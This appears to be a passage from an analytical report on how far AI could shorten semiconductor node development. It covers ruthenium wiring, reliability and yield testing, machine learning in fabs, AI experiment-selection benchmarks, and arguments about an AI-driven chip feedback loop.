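A research centre can make ruthenium wires with existing equipment, and imec says that its vias are compatible with the metal-etching tools now on sale. But logic factories bought their wiring tools for copper. Tokei told Semiconductor Engineering that any change there "can only be gradual", so imec proposes starting with a single level of ruthenium and adding more in later generations. imec also notes that companies will pay for new tools and materials only if they can use them for several generations. Companies may therefore never buy the tools for a metal that is the best choice at one node but obsolete at the next.

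Installing the tools is the shorter part of the wait. In 2007, the ITRS set a target of 12 weeks to bring a new process into a working factory, from moving in the equipment to finishing the first lot. The target assumed that the factory kept 80% of its equipment. It also excluded first-of-a-kind machines, which a new material may require.

ALD also needs a precursor for the new metal. Researchers can use the model by Gu and colleagues to choose which precursors to try, but a supplier then has to make the chosen one in quantity with consistent purity, and a toolmaker has to build a chamber that suits it. Suppliers have little reason to invest until a chipmaker commits, but the chipmaker has to test the gas and the tool first. Demand from a large customer can change this, as it has in flash memory. According to Wong and colleagues, Lam now dominates sales of molybdenum deposition tools and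 is taking business from Applied Materials' tungsten machines.

### What AI could have saved

If ruthenium wires enter production in 2030, about 17 years will have passed since imec began studying the metal. The first four or five years, up to the 2017 patent and the working lines of 2018, went to choosing ruthenium and proving that it conducts well in narrow lines. The other 12 or more will have gone to integration and waiting. Finding the metal therefore took at most a quarter to a third of the time, and AI could have saved only part of that, because there are few metallic elements to choose from and imec had already been working on ruthenium for about three years when Gall's calculations for the twenty most conductive ones appeared in 2016.

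Integration offers AI more room to save time. Suppose that finding a stack of layers that resists etch damage took 20 short loops in a row, each with three days of processing, six of measurement and one to decide what to try next, for a total of 200 days. An algorithm that halved the number of loops would save 100 days. If faster measurement also cut each loop to four days, the search would take 40 days, saving 160. Across four such problems solved one after another, the saving would be about 21 months. This depends on having a measurement that works on the new metal from the start and on the problems showing up in a short loop. When a fault appears only in a full flow, each cycle takes weeks or months, however well an algorithm chooses the next experiment.

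Chipmakers spent the remaining years waiting for copper to become bad enough to justify replacing it. Tokei says that imec's ruthenium wires already perform slightly better than copper at a pitch of 36 nanometres, "but you don't take just a slightly better process and implement it." Imec expects the change at a pitch of 18 nanometres. Only a metal much better than copper could have shortened the wait, because chipmakers would have switched to it earlier.

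The candidate compounds from current DFT screens would also wait years to reach production. imec places them in the fifth generation of its wiring plan, after four generations of ruthenium. If each generation lasted one node of 2.5 years and the first arrived in 2030, a compound wire would reach production in about 2040. Engineers would have well over a decade to integrate it, so finding the right compound a year sooner would matter less than finding one that can be deposited, etched and polished.

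## Proving reliability and yield

A material that gets through hundreds of process steps must then keep working for years in customers' products. Chipmakers can't wait ten years to see whether it does, so they stress samples with heat, voltage and current until some fail, then calculate how long the same parts would last in normal use. They must also show that enough of the chips on each wafer work.

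*Statistical Interpretation of Life Test* (Chen, 2023) describes industry guidelines that divide the qualification of a new process into two levels. Engineers first test special structures, such as single wires and patches of insulator, to learn how each part wears out. They then test a working circuit made with the whole process. The guidelines list the tests but set no pass marks.

### Electromigration and Black's equation

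As electromigration pushes atoms along a wire, they pile up at one end and leave a void at the other, and the wire's resistance rises until the circuit fails. Engineers estimate the life of a wire with Black's equation, a formula based on tests:

median life = A × j⁻ⁿ × exp(Eₐ / kT)

Here j is the current density, T the absolute temperature and k Boltzmann's constant. Eₐ, the activation energy, is roughly the energy an atom needs to move to a new position. Engineers find A and n by fitting the formula to test results, and n is usually between 1 and 2. Comparing a hot test with normal use at the same current removes A and j:

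acceleration = exp[(Eₐ / k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

With an activation energy of 0.9 eV, a test at 300 °C (573 K) speeds up failure about 12,000 times compared with use at 105 °C (378 K). It therefore reproduces ten years of use (87,600 hours) in about 7.3 hours. A higher current shortens the test further. If lifetime falls with the square of the current (n = 2), tripling the current makes wires fail in one-ninth the time.

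In practice the tests take several weeks to months, according to Beyne, Croes and colleagues, in *Low-Frequency Noise Measurements for Electromigration Characterization in BEOL Interconnects*. Engineers have to repeat them at several temperatures and currents to find Eₐ and n. They also need more than the median, because a chip with millions of wires can fail when the first one does. Failure times usually follow a lognormal distribution, for which:

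time until one wire in a million fails = median life × exp(−4.75 × s)

The number s describes how widely the failure times vary. *Experimental Characterization of Electromigration-Induced Stress Evolution in a 22nm-Technology* (Rothe, Lienig and colleagues, 2026) reports measured values of about 0.5 to 1.0 in copper wires. At those values, the first wire in a million would fail at 1/11 to 1/116 of the median life. For that wire to last ten years, the median life would have to be 11 to 116 times as long as that, and the 7.3-hour test would take 3 to 35 days.

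### When the test measures the wrong thing

Because the activation energy is in the exponent, a small error in it greatly changes the predicted lifetime. If the true value were 0.8 eV instead of 0.9, the same 7.3 hours would represent only 3.5 years of use. Real values vary by more than that, even for one metal. Beyne and colleagues found 0.80–0.85 eV in most of their 22-nanometre copper wires, and more than 0.90 eV in the best wires with a ruthenium liner. *Solute-Aware Stochastic Korhonen Model of Electromigration in Wide vs Near-Bamboo Al-Cu Lines* (Dingari and Heskett, 2026) cites a drop from 2.2 eV in copper wires whose grains span the wire to 0.72 eV in those made of many small grains. Engineers therefore have to measure the value again when the wire's structure changes.

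Heat can also change which mechanism causes the failure. Suppose atoms can move along two paths, the first with an activation energy of 1.8 eV and the second with 1.0 eV, and that the first carries ten times as many atoms as the second at 300 °C. A test at that temperature would mostly measure the first path. At 105 °C, the second path would carry over 400 times as many atoms as the first, and an engineer who extrapolated with 1.8 eV would overestimate the wire's life nearly 400 times.

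The effect is smaller in the older aluminium wires that Dingari and Heskett simulated, which contain a little copper to slow electromigration. More of the copper dissolves at high temperatures, which changes how the aluminium moves. Black's equation, fitted to results at 250–300 °C, overestimated the time to the first void at 150 °C by up to 2.33 times.

Ruthenium is harder to test because it lasts so long. Beyne and colleagues explain that engineers need extreme temperatures and currents to make it fail within a reasonable time, and that these can change the metal's grains or cause a failure that would never happen in use. They measured electrical noise instead. The current through a wire fluctuates slightly, and at a given frequency the fluctuations are strongest at a particular temperature. That temperature gives the activation energy:

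Eₐ = −kT × ln(2πf × τ₀)

Here f is the frequency and τ₀ is a time set by the vibration of the metal's atoms, 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ seconds for copper. In a 30-nanometre copper wire, the noise at 5 hertz peaked at about 65 °C, which gives 0.76 eV, compared with 0.74 eV from the conventional test. The noise measurement can be done at or below 200 °C and leaves the wire intact.

For ruthenium, the method gave an activation energy of about 1 eV, which the group attributes to atoms moving along the surface. But *Metal reliability mechanisms in Ruthenium interconnects* (2020) reports about 1.8 eV and attributes it to movement along grain boundaries. The first value implies that failure is 34,000 times faster at 300 °C than at 105 °C, and the second implies that it is 145 million times faster. The two values may describe different paths, in which case the lower one is the safer basis for predicting life at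 normal temperatures.

The same noise measurements gave tungsten an activation energy of only 0.73–0.75 eV, lower than that of most of the copper wires. Tungsten has the highest cohesive energy of any metal, so a computational screen that used cohesive energy to predict resistance to electromigration would have ranked it first. Such a screen models a perfect crystal, but atoms in a real wire move through defects and along boundaries.

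### Why simulation doesn't replace the tests

The standard physical model of electromigration, Korhonen's equation, describes how moving atoms build up mechanical stress in a wire. A void forms when the stress reaches a critical value. In some short wires, the stress pushes back hard enough to stop the atoms before a void forms, so these wires never fail. Black's equation leaves this effect out, and the current limits based on it are stricter than many wires need.

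Rothe and colleagues tested the model at 300 °C on copper wires 15 to 200 micrometres long from a GlobalFoundries 22-nanometre process. They tried two ways of finding the model's parameters. The first roughly fitted the short wires but predicted that the longest would last about five times as long as they did. The second fitted the longest wires but underestimated the life of the shorter ones by 71% to 97%. No set of parameters fitted all the results. The tests covered a well-established metal at a single temperature, and the group lacked the laboratory capacity to test others.

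Researchers have trained neural networks to solve Korhonen's equation faster. This helps chip designers who have to check millions of wires, but the solutions still contain the equation's errors.

### Insulators and transistors

The insulator between two wires, or under a transistor's gate, also wears out. The electric field gradually creates defects in it, and when enough of them line up, current breaks through. Engineers speed this up in tests by applying extra voltage, but they have to choose a formula to extrapolate from the results to normal use.

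Suppose an insulator lasts 10 hours at 1.6 volts and 30 hours at 1.5 volts. If its lifetime triples with each 0.1-volt reduction, it would last about 7.5 years at 0.8 volts. If its lifetime instead follows a power of the voltage, the same two measurements give about 150 years. Engineers use both kinds of formula, but only the second predicts that this insulator would meet a ten-year target. They have to test at lower voltages to tell which is right, and failures take longer to appear there.

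Transistors usually age through gradual changes in their electrical behaviour. In bias temperature instability, voltage and heat trap charge in or near the gate insulator, which changes the voltage at which the transistor turns on. In hot-carrier damage, fast-moving electrons harm the same region. Heating is not always the right way to accelerate ageing. JEDEC's *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2009), an industry standard, includes a test for hot-carrier damage at 50 °C or below. According to the standard, temperatures above 180 °C can also suppress stress migration, in which voids form in metal without any current.

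### What the tests show for ruthenium

Huang's IBM paper, *Trends and Challenges in Interconnect Reliability under 24nm pitch*, reports that ruthenium wires at an 18-nanometre pitch resist electromigration better than copper and can carry more direct current. Heat may become the limit instead. According to calculations in the 2020 work on ruthenium, a wire carrying the maximum current allowed by electromigration would heat itself by more than 100 °C, which could slow the chip.

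The vias also look strong. In the test described earlier, none failed in 135 hours at 330 °C. Assuming an activation energy of 1 eV, that is equivalent to about 1,400 years at 105 °C and the same current. Assuming 0.7 eV, it is equivalent to 47 years. The test can't rule out a rare bad via, because finding one depends on how many vias the engineers tested. *The Intermixing Study of Cu/Ru Interface in Dual-damascene Scheme for Advanced Interconnect* (Noh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested copper wiring on top of ruthenium and found no mixing of the two metals, which matters for imec's plan to start with a single ruthenium level.

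The insulation between the wires has less margin. Abstracts in imec's *2022 International Interconnect Technology Conference (IITC)* report that ruthenium wires separated by air gaps would last ten years at 100 °C and just over 0.75 volts. Moisture could enter the gaps, but 1,000 hours at 85 °C and 85% humidity caused no significant change. In 2025, *Two-metal-level semi-damascene interconnect with variable width bottom metal* also extrapolated a life of more than ten years at 100 °C, for wires four times as tall as they are wide. But yield was the more immediate problem, because half of those structures had already failed due to leakage.

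Researchers are still finding new effects. In *Revealing the Origins of Thermally Induced Anomaly*, Shah, Delie and colleagues (2026) investigate unexpected behaviour that heat causes in ruthenium wires at the same pitch.

### The 1,000-hour test

After testing separate structures, engineers test finished chips. JEDEC's standard life test runs 77 chips from each of three non-consecutive lots for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, at or above both 125 °C and the maximum rated voltage. The test allows no failures. The chips must be made in the same factory and with the same process as those customers will receive. A new design made with a qualified process may need only one lot.

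The number of years the test represents depends on how hot the chip runs. JEDEC calculates that with an activation energy of 0.7 eV, 1,000 hours at 125 °C equals nine years at 55 °C. For a chip that runs at 105 °C, the same formula gives only four months. Engineers therefore also need the separate tests of wires, insulators and transistors, because they can stress these parts much harder than a complete chip.

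The number of chips sets another limit. If each has a probability p of failing the test, the chance that all n survive is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−np)

To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below p, engineers need to test about 3/p chips and see no failures. If the true rate were p or higher, a test of that size would have at most about a 5% chance of showing no failures.

| Failure rate to rule out | Chips needed, none failing |
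|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

Testing JEDEC's 231 chips is enough to show, at 90% confidence, that fewer than 1% would fail. Chen assumes that chips fail at a constant rate over time and converts the same result into an upper limit, also at 90% confidence, of about 10,000 failures per billion hours of operation at the test temperature. Dividing by JEDEC's acceleration factor of 78.6 gives 127 failures per billion hours at 55 °C, so a process could pass even if 0.11% of its chips failed each year. JEDEC says that predicting failure rates usually takes larger samples, and GlobalSpec's summary of a later revision repeats the warning.

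No algorithm can get around this limit by choosing the 231 chips more cleverly, unless engineers know something else about how the chips fail. Engineers can get more information from each sample, for example by connecting thousands of vias in one test structure or by measuring gradual drift instead of waiting for a failure. Both methods still depend on the right model of the failure.

### Yield and rare defects

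The simplest formula for yield assumes that fatal defects fall at random across the wafer. If a chip has an area A and there are D fatal defects per unit area, it has A × D defects on average, and the chance of having none is:

yield = exp(−A × D)

With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a chip of 1 square centimetre has a yield of 90%, while one of 8 square centimetres, the size of a large AI processor, has a yield of 45%. To reach 90%, the larger chip needs a defect density about one eighth as high. Real defects often cluster, which makes yield somewhat higher than these figures, and designers can raise it further by including spare circuits.

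The formula can also be used to estimate a product's yield from that of a smaller structure. TSMC's memory array for A14 had a yield close to 90%. If a product had ten times as much area exposed to the same defects, and no way to repair them, its yield would be about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

Ruthenium wires are further from the yield that chips need. *Demonstration of MP18-26nm Ru Semi-Damascene Spacer-is-Dielectric SADP Integration* (Wu, Decoster and colleagues) reported a yield of more than 70% for test wires at an 18-nanometre pitch. Delie, Decoster and colleagues (2025) changed the materials of the etching mask, which raised the yield above 80% and cut the cost of the metal layer by 60%. A yield of 80% means an average of 0.22 defects per test structure. If a chip contained 1,000 times as much wiring as the structure and needed a yield of 90%, defects would have to be about 2,100 times rarer.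 Some of the failures probably occur because wires across part of the wafer are the wrong width, which engineers can correct all at once.

Rare defects appear only when the factory processes many wafers. A fault that affects one wafer in 1,000 usually won't appear in a single lot. By the 3/p rule, finding it with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 wafers, or 120 full lots. A development line that runs 1,000 wafers a month would need three months, while a factory that runs 50,000 would need about two days. The wafers should also come from many lots and tools, because a problem such as a badly cleaned chamber affects a whole group of wafers. Engineers therefore keep raising yield after volume production begins, as TSMC did with N2.

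### Where machine learning saves time

Inspection tools find far more marks on a wafer than engineers can examine. A neural network trained on labelled microscope images can sort them into scratches, particles, broken wires and harmless variations. Suppose a tool flags 10,000 marks, of which 100 are real defects, and that the network recognises 95% of the real defects and wrongly keeps 5% of the harmless marks. Engineers then have 590 images to check instead of 10,000, but they miss five defects. That may be acceptable in a mature process, but with a new metal the five could be a kind of defect that nobody has labelled yet.

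Once engineers know what the defect is, they have to find the step that caused it. Semiconductor Engineering's *When And Where To Implement AI/ML In Fabs* describes a case from the software company PDF Solutions. A factory's yield had dropped, and an initial diagnosis pointed to ten process steps, with thousands of sensors on each tool. Machine learning narrowed the search to one etching tool that could process only a few wafers before it needed cleaning. Engineers then found that a rubber seal fitted incorrectly during maintenance had let gas leak into the chamber. PDF Solutions gives no figure for the time saved, and the engineers still had to confirm the cause.

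Such searches need data from many lots. If 10,000 sensor readings have nothing to do with a fault, about 100 will still appear related to it at a 1% threshold. About one of those will appear related again in a second, independent lot, and a third lot will almost certainly rule it out. PDF's software looks for signals that recur across lots. An executive at Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that a yield model based on one lot of 25 wafers improves greatly with data from 5,000 wafers, and again with 500,000. Machine learning is therefore most useful for improving yield during the production ramp and less useful in early development.

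Models can also help engineers choose what to test. PDF says machine learning can predict from a chip's layout which areas are likely to fail, using earlier failures as examples. Engineers could copy those areas onto test wafers and find problems before customers' designs arrive. But examples from copper wiring may not apply to ruthenium wiring.

Predicting lifetime early could save more time. In one of Beyne and colleagues' copper wires, the noise increased before the resistance began to rise, after 330 minutes of stress. Wires with more noise at the start also tended to form voids sooner. A model trained on such signals could estimate which wires will fail first, although engineers would still have to run some wires to failure to check its estimates.

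*AI-driven variability-aware physics-based EM simulation framework for jmax estimation* instead uses a machine-learning model to generate many possible arrangements of grains and a physical model to calculate how long each virtual wire would last. In a test case, the highest safe current density fell by about 30% as the wire narrowed from 45 to 20 nanometres. Engineers can use such estimates to set provisional design rules and choose which widths to test, but Rothe's results are a reason to measure actual lifetimes before relying on the estimates.

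The remaining waits are mostly for wafers and tests. For a process with about 100 mask layers, a normal lot takes 14 to 21 weeks, and the life test adds six. If chips fail and engineers have to change the process, the next attempt takes 20 to 27 weeks, plus the time to find the cause and package the new chips. Finding the cause in two days instead of two weeks would save 12 days, but catching the fault on a short loop before the first attempt would save 20 to 27 weeks. Higher voltage can shorten the life test for some kinds of failure, as JEDEC notes, but only after engineers have measured how those failures respond to it.

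## Whether the interval between nodes could shorten

Engineers spend much of development waiting for wafers and tests. An AI system could shorten development substantially if it eliminated some of those waits, but not if it only sped up engineers' decisions. The interval between nodes also depends on factors outside the laboratory, such as when customers are willing to redesign their chips.

### A formula for development time

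Suppose engineers need N learning cycles, one after another. Each cycle takes c months to process and measure the wafers and d months to decide what to change. Final qualification takes another R months:

development time = N × (c + d) + R

The inputs below are illustrative and don't describe any particular chipmaker. They assume 12 cycles, each with 2 months for wafers and measurement and half a month for a decision, plus 6 months for qualification. A hot lot takes about two months for a process with 100 mask layers. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

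| Change | N | c | d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12 | 2 months | 0.5 months | 36 months |
| Decisions ten times as fast | 12 | 2 months | 0.05 months | 30.6 months |
| Half as many cycles | 6 | 2 months | 0.05 months | 18.3 months |
| Wafers twice as fast | 6 | 1 month | 0.05 months | 12.3 months |

Making decisions ten times as fast would cut the 36-month total by 5.4 months, or 15%, and even instant decisions would cut it by only 6. Running fewer cycles would save far more time, because each cycle avoided removes both a round of wafers and a decision. Halving the number of cycles, N, would alone reduce the total to 21 months. Processing wafers twice as fast would alone reduce it to 24, and halving qualification time would alone reduce it to 33.

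The savings from the three changes in the table can't simply be added together. Separately, they save 5.4, 15 and 12 months, and subtracting all three would leave a total of 3.6 months, less than qualification alone takes. The savings overlap because halving the number of cycles also halves the waiting that faster wafers can shorten. A company that adds together the savings its suppliers advertise will therefore overestimate the time it can save.

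Cutting cycles is also risky. If each attempt at qualification has a chance f of failing, engineers need 1/(1 − f) attempts on average. Skipping two cycles saves 5 months. But if skipping them raises the chance of failure from zero to one half, then on average qualification will take 12 months instead of 6, and the project will finish a month later than it would have with all 12 cycles.

### Choosing better experiments

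The best measurements of how well AI chooses experiments come from machine-learning research, where experiments run on computers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 AI models with human experts on eight research tasks, such as selecting the data for training a language model. Each model described an experiment without writing any code, a separate agent ran it on a single NVIDIA H100 processor, and the model studied the result and designed the next one. Each attempt had 40 hours of processor time. At least two experts tried every task under the same rules, and the best expert attempt became the standard for judging the models.

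The main score is a ratio:

compute multiplier = processor time the expert needed ÷ processor time the model needed to reach the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

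If chip engineers could reduce their learning cycles by the same factor, 12 cycles would become about 5, and the 36 months in the example would become 19. The ends of the confidence interval give 32 and 13 months. The trend can't continue for long in a formula like this, because a process needs at least one cycle, and development still takes 8.5 months with N = 1.

The gain is likely to be smaller on wafers. The multiplier measures processor time, not the number of experiments. A researcher in TasteVal could watch the results and cancel a run that was going badly, which saves computing time without reducing the number of experiments. Chip engineers can also stop a batch of wafers early, but many faults show up only in finished circuits.

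The tasks also had a clear score, usually available in under ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to make that difference statistically significant, and the experts had not attempted the harder version. If the multiplier of Opus 5.5 fell by the same proportion, it would be about 1.1, and the 36 months would shrink only to 33. A new chip process has several conflicting targets, and one of them, reliability, takes weeks or months to measure.

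The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real. The best human researchers began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Failing to repeat experiments would do more damage in a factory, where tools drift and a false lead can use up a two-month cycle.

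In two of the process experiments described earlier, Lam Research's etching game and NTT's film growth, using an algorithm reduced the number of successive rounds by a factor of only about 1.16, which would shorten the example from 36 months to about 32. That figure may be too low for a whole process, because both experiments concern single steps and the NTT comparison probably understates the gain. But halving N, as the table assumes, would be a much larger reduction than either experiment found.

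More thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed. Jaffe and Sherburn tried a version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep working while an experiment ran, until it had produced a large amount of text or the experiment finished. This version wrote down numerical predictions, set conditions for abandoning a run and searched the literature more widely. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version and cost 53% more, although the uncertainty range includes no gain in efficiency. In the example, doubling the time for each decision from half a month to a month saves time overall only if it eliminates more than two of the 12 cycles. If the agent does its thinking while the wafers are in the factory, d does not increase.

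An agent can also save a cycle by predicting its result. On 1,173 past experiments from TasteVal, the best models had closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows. If the trend holds, they will close 90% of it by about October 2030. These models could see earlier results from the same project, so an engineer starting on an unfamiliar metal shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

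According to *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste*, AI 2027, a 2025 forecast of AI research, held that delays in hardware would bring sharply diminishing returns without better selection of experiments. The same reasoning applies more strongly to chip processes, because the delays are longer.

### More wafers, faster wafers and robots

A company can also reduce the number of cycles by running more tests in each one. Suppose engineers are looking for the highest setting a film can withstand, out of 4,096 possible values. One test in the middle of the range shows which half contains the answer. Three evenly spaced tests show which quarter contains it, and 15 show which sixteenth. Since 2¹² = 4⁶ = 16³ = 4,096, the search takes 12 cycles with one test per cycle, 6 cycles with three tests, and 3 cycles with 15 tests.

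| Tests per cycle | Cycles in a row | Total tests | Development time in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 36 months |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 21 months |
| 15 | 3 | 45 | 13.5 months |

Halving the cycles requires only 50% more tests, but halving them again multiplies the tests by 2.5. Chipmakers already run many lots in parallel, so they have probably made most of the reductions in cycles that require few extra tests.

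Extra wafers also help only with questions that engineers can write down in advance. Engineers can't plan to test a fix for an unexpected reaction between two films until someone has seen the reaction. Jaffe and Sherburn make the same point about computing. A larger cluster allows more experiments in each round, but it doesn't add rounds of learning as a longer project does. They measured progress on one processor for that reason, and their multiplier doesn't measure the value of doubling the equipment.

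Processing lots faster shortens every cycle. The last row of the first table requires wafers to be processed and measured in a month, but even a super-hot lot takes about five weeks for processing alone. To run every lot in a development programme that fast, a company would need a line with far more equipment than its wafers normally use.

Elon Musk's companies SpaceX, Tesla and xAI plan a complex called Terafab, which would start with a factory in Austin, Texas. Wccftech's *Elon Musk Unveils TeraFab* quotes him as saying that putting mask-making, chip production and testing in one building would create "an incredibly fast recursive loop for improving chip design." According to NeuronFeed's *Musk Unveils $20B Terafab Chip Factory in Austin*, he wants each pass through that loop to take less than a week.

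Completing 100 mask layers in a week would allow 1.7 hours per layer, while the industry's target for super-hot lots was nearly 8 hours. At that speed, a week is enough for about 22 layers, so the plan is more believable for changing the upper wiring on wafers that already have transistors. Built In's *What Is Elon Musk's Terafab Project?* describes the loop as a way to adjust a chip's masks after testing it. Engineers can do that many times without changing the process that makes the chip.

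If Musk's target did apply to a full process, c would fall to about a quarter of a month and the total in the example to 15 months. Decisions would then take two thirds of every cycle, and making them ten times as fast would cut the total by more than a third, to 9.6 months. The value of fast AI therefore depends on how quickly wafers are processed, and it is small today because processing is slow.

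Automated laboratories help mainly earlier in development, when researchers are working on single films, as at NTT. Large chip factories already move wafers by robot, so automation has less to add there. A laboratory that tests films three times as fast will shorten pathfinding, but the next node won't necessarily arrive sooner, as the example of overlapping stages showed.

### Applied Materials' EPIC Center

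The formula leaves out the time companies lose when a technology passes from one organisation to another. Applied Materials, the largest maker of chipmaking equipment, opened the EPIC Center in Sunnyvale, California, on 12 October 2026 to reduce this loss. *The AI boom is sending Silicon Valley back to the future* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the investment should reach $5 billion. The company aims to cut the time from "concept to commercialization" from 10–12 years to as little as six.

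Applied attributes the saving to putting chipmakers and equipment engineers in one place. Applied Materials' *Accelerating AI innovation at the EPIC Center* describes traditional development as a relay, with research in one place, equipment development in another and pilot production in a third. The company says the handoffs have delayed the industry by years at a time. At EPIC, teams from Intel, TSMC, Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung are to work beside Applied's engineers and use its new equipment early, with separate private areas for competitors. Chief executive Gary Dickerson told Oreskovic that until companies work together in the laboratory, "they don't know what they don't know." If they learn sooner that an idea can't be manufactured, they would waste fewer cycles on it, reducing N.

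Applied Materials' partnership with SCREEN, a Japanese maker of wafer-cleaning tools, shows how this might work. Deposition and etching leave residues, and the right way to clean them off depends on the film that comes next. Applied Materials (2026) expects faster learning cycles when the two companies' engineers can adjust their steps together. In its announcement with Intel, the company likewise says that new transistors and wiring need closer collaboration between research and manufacturing. Applied Materials (2026) also says that access to industrial tools can "shave years off" universities' development of new materials. A university group that finds a promising conductor usually cannot test whether it survives hundreds of other process steps.

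In these accounts, AI is mainly the reason for the hurry, because AI companies want better chips sooner. Applied uses faster simulations in its work with NVIDIA, described earlier, and these may also help at EPIC. But none of the statements above credits AI with any of the four to six years. If the centre meets its target, that will be evidence for putting people and tools in one place, but little evidence about AI's effect unless Applied separates the two.

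The time saving is only a target for now, and its wording has varied. IoT World Today's *Applied Materials Invests $4B in Chip R&D Center* reported an earlier plan to open EPIC in early 2026 and save "several years". By May 2026, Express Computer's *Applied Materials partners with SCREEN to bring advanced wafer cleaning technologies* put the saving at up to half. Even with a technology that began as a concept on the day EPIC opened, no one could confirm the six-year figure before October 2032.

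Six years from concept isn't comparable to Wei's five to seven years for a technology such as A14, because a concept can exist for years before a chipmaker begins to develop a node around it. EPIC also does only research, so the handoff closest to volume production remains, in which a chipmaker moves the finished process into its own factory.

### The argument from a feedback loop

The argument that the interval could shorten much more comes from people who study how AI might speed up its own development. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe a loop in which AI designs better chips, which run more and better AI, which then designs still better chips. They think there is about a 65% chance that this loop alone would make progress accelerate, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.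 Their argument depends on several premises, some stronger than others.

They assume that AI will eventually do all the intellectual work of hardware research at companies such as TSMC, NVIDIA and ASML, which makes lithography scanners. They expect this to happen later than in software because chip researchers learn much of their craft from one another rather than from documents, which leaves less material to train on, and because an AI system must wait for physical experiments to learn whether its ideas work. TasteVal gives their assumption some support, since a model beat good human researchers at choosing experiments, though only experiments that a computer could run and score.

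The next claim is that research yields enough improvement to keep the loop growing. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) address this in a companion piece, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, which they call a rough research note. They use r for the number of times output doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of output arrives sooner than the last, because the larger output more than makes up for the larger effort needed. They estimate r at about 5 for computing power per dollar, then lower it to 3 because they assume intellectual work is only 60% of the input. They double that to 6 because more computing power also allows people to train more capable models, and reduce the result to about 4 because the easiest improvements come first.

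The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. To keep density doubling at the same pace, the number of researchers had to grow by about 7% a year for a little more than four decades.

The two findings are compatible. If research effort grows by 7% a year for a long time, its running total also grows by about 7% a year. Density that doubles every two years grows at a continuous rate of about 35% a year, and 35 ÷ 7 = 5, the same r that Davidson and colleagues begin with. The match may be partly luck, because their figure is for computing power per dollar, but it shows that both findings can be right about the history. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, commenting on an earlier version of Bloom's work, questions why anyone should expect a fixed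 number of researchers to keep doubling density. After 25 doublings, a chip is more than 30 million times as dense as the original, so the next doubling has to add more than 30 million times the original density.

Bloom's figure does affect how much extra research would be needed to shorten the interval. At 7% growth a year, research effort doubles in about ten years. An AI system that doubled the industry's research effort once could therefore sustain the present pace for about ten years without hiring, or speed it up for a while, but not both. Shortening the interval permanently would take AI effort that keeps growing, which the feedback loop is supposed to provide.

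The weakest step is the one that reduces r from 5 to 3. Multiplying by the share of intellectual work amounts to assuming this formula:

output = (thinking)³ × (experiments and equipment)²

In this formula, twice the thinking gives eight times the output with no extra wafers, and thinking can make up for missing experiments without limit. The development-time formula does have a limit. If all 12 cycles are still necessary, unlimited thinking shortens the example from 36 months to 30. Even if it made 11 of the cycles unnecessary, one round of wafers and the qualification tests would still take 8 months, which is 4.5 times as fast as before. Going further would require faster wafer processing or shorter tests. The historical data can't show which formula is right, because the industry's researchers and laboratories grew together, so nobody has seen what happens when only one of them grows many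 times over.

Davidson and colleagues allow months to bring a new technology into factories and many more months to produce enough chips to matter. They expect AI to shorten these delays as it improves. They point out that fruit flies, and so their brains, can double in number within days, but say it is hard to know whether chip technology could double that fast. "Months" is a fair estimate for a new chip design on an existing process, which can go into manufacture within weeks, but it is much too short for a new wiring metal, as ruthenium shows.

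Davidson and colleagues argue that although basic materials science is slow, chip design and ASML's research contribute more to progress, so the loop need not wait for materials science. That may be true of computing power per dollar, since NVIDIA can redesign its processors several times on one node, and each redesign may deliver more computing for the money. But the argument doesn't apply to the interval between nodes, because much of a new node consists of materials and integration. AI chips could improve rapidly, as they expect, while full nodes still arrive every two to three years.

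They also argue that energy efficiency can still improve by a factor of about 100 within the current kind of chip technology, and by about a million before chips reach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. This premise looks sound for the next few decades. A node that cuts power by 25–30% improves energy efficiency by a factor of 1.33 to 1.43, so reaching a factor of 100 with such nodes alone would take 13 to 16 of them, or more than 30 years at the present pace. Physical limits on energy therefore leave room for faster progress, even if a particular transistor or metal reaches its own limits much sooner.

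### Customers' schedules and the cost of a node

A14 is a small example of faster development that has not shortened the interval. In July, Shilov's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* (2026) reported that the process was progressing faster than N2 had at the same stage, but TSMC did not bring its 2028 date forward. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026) now puts volume production in the second half of that year. N2 began volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025, so the interval will be about 2.6 to 3.2 years, somewhat longer than the 2.5 years assumed in the earlier calculations.

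Customers need much of the remaining time to design their chips, check them and have test versions made. TSMC announced in November 2026 that version 0.9 of the A14 design kit was ready, which leaves customers 20 to 25 months for this work before volume production. If TSMC finished the process a year early, it would have few products to make with it. Better AI tools for chip design could shorten this period, and a faster process team could release the kit sooner, but the chips would arrive earlier only if both happened.

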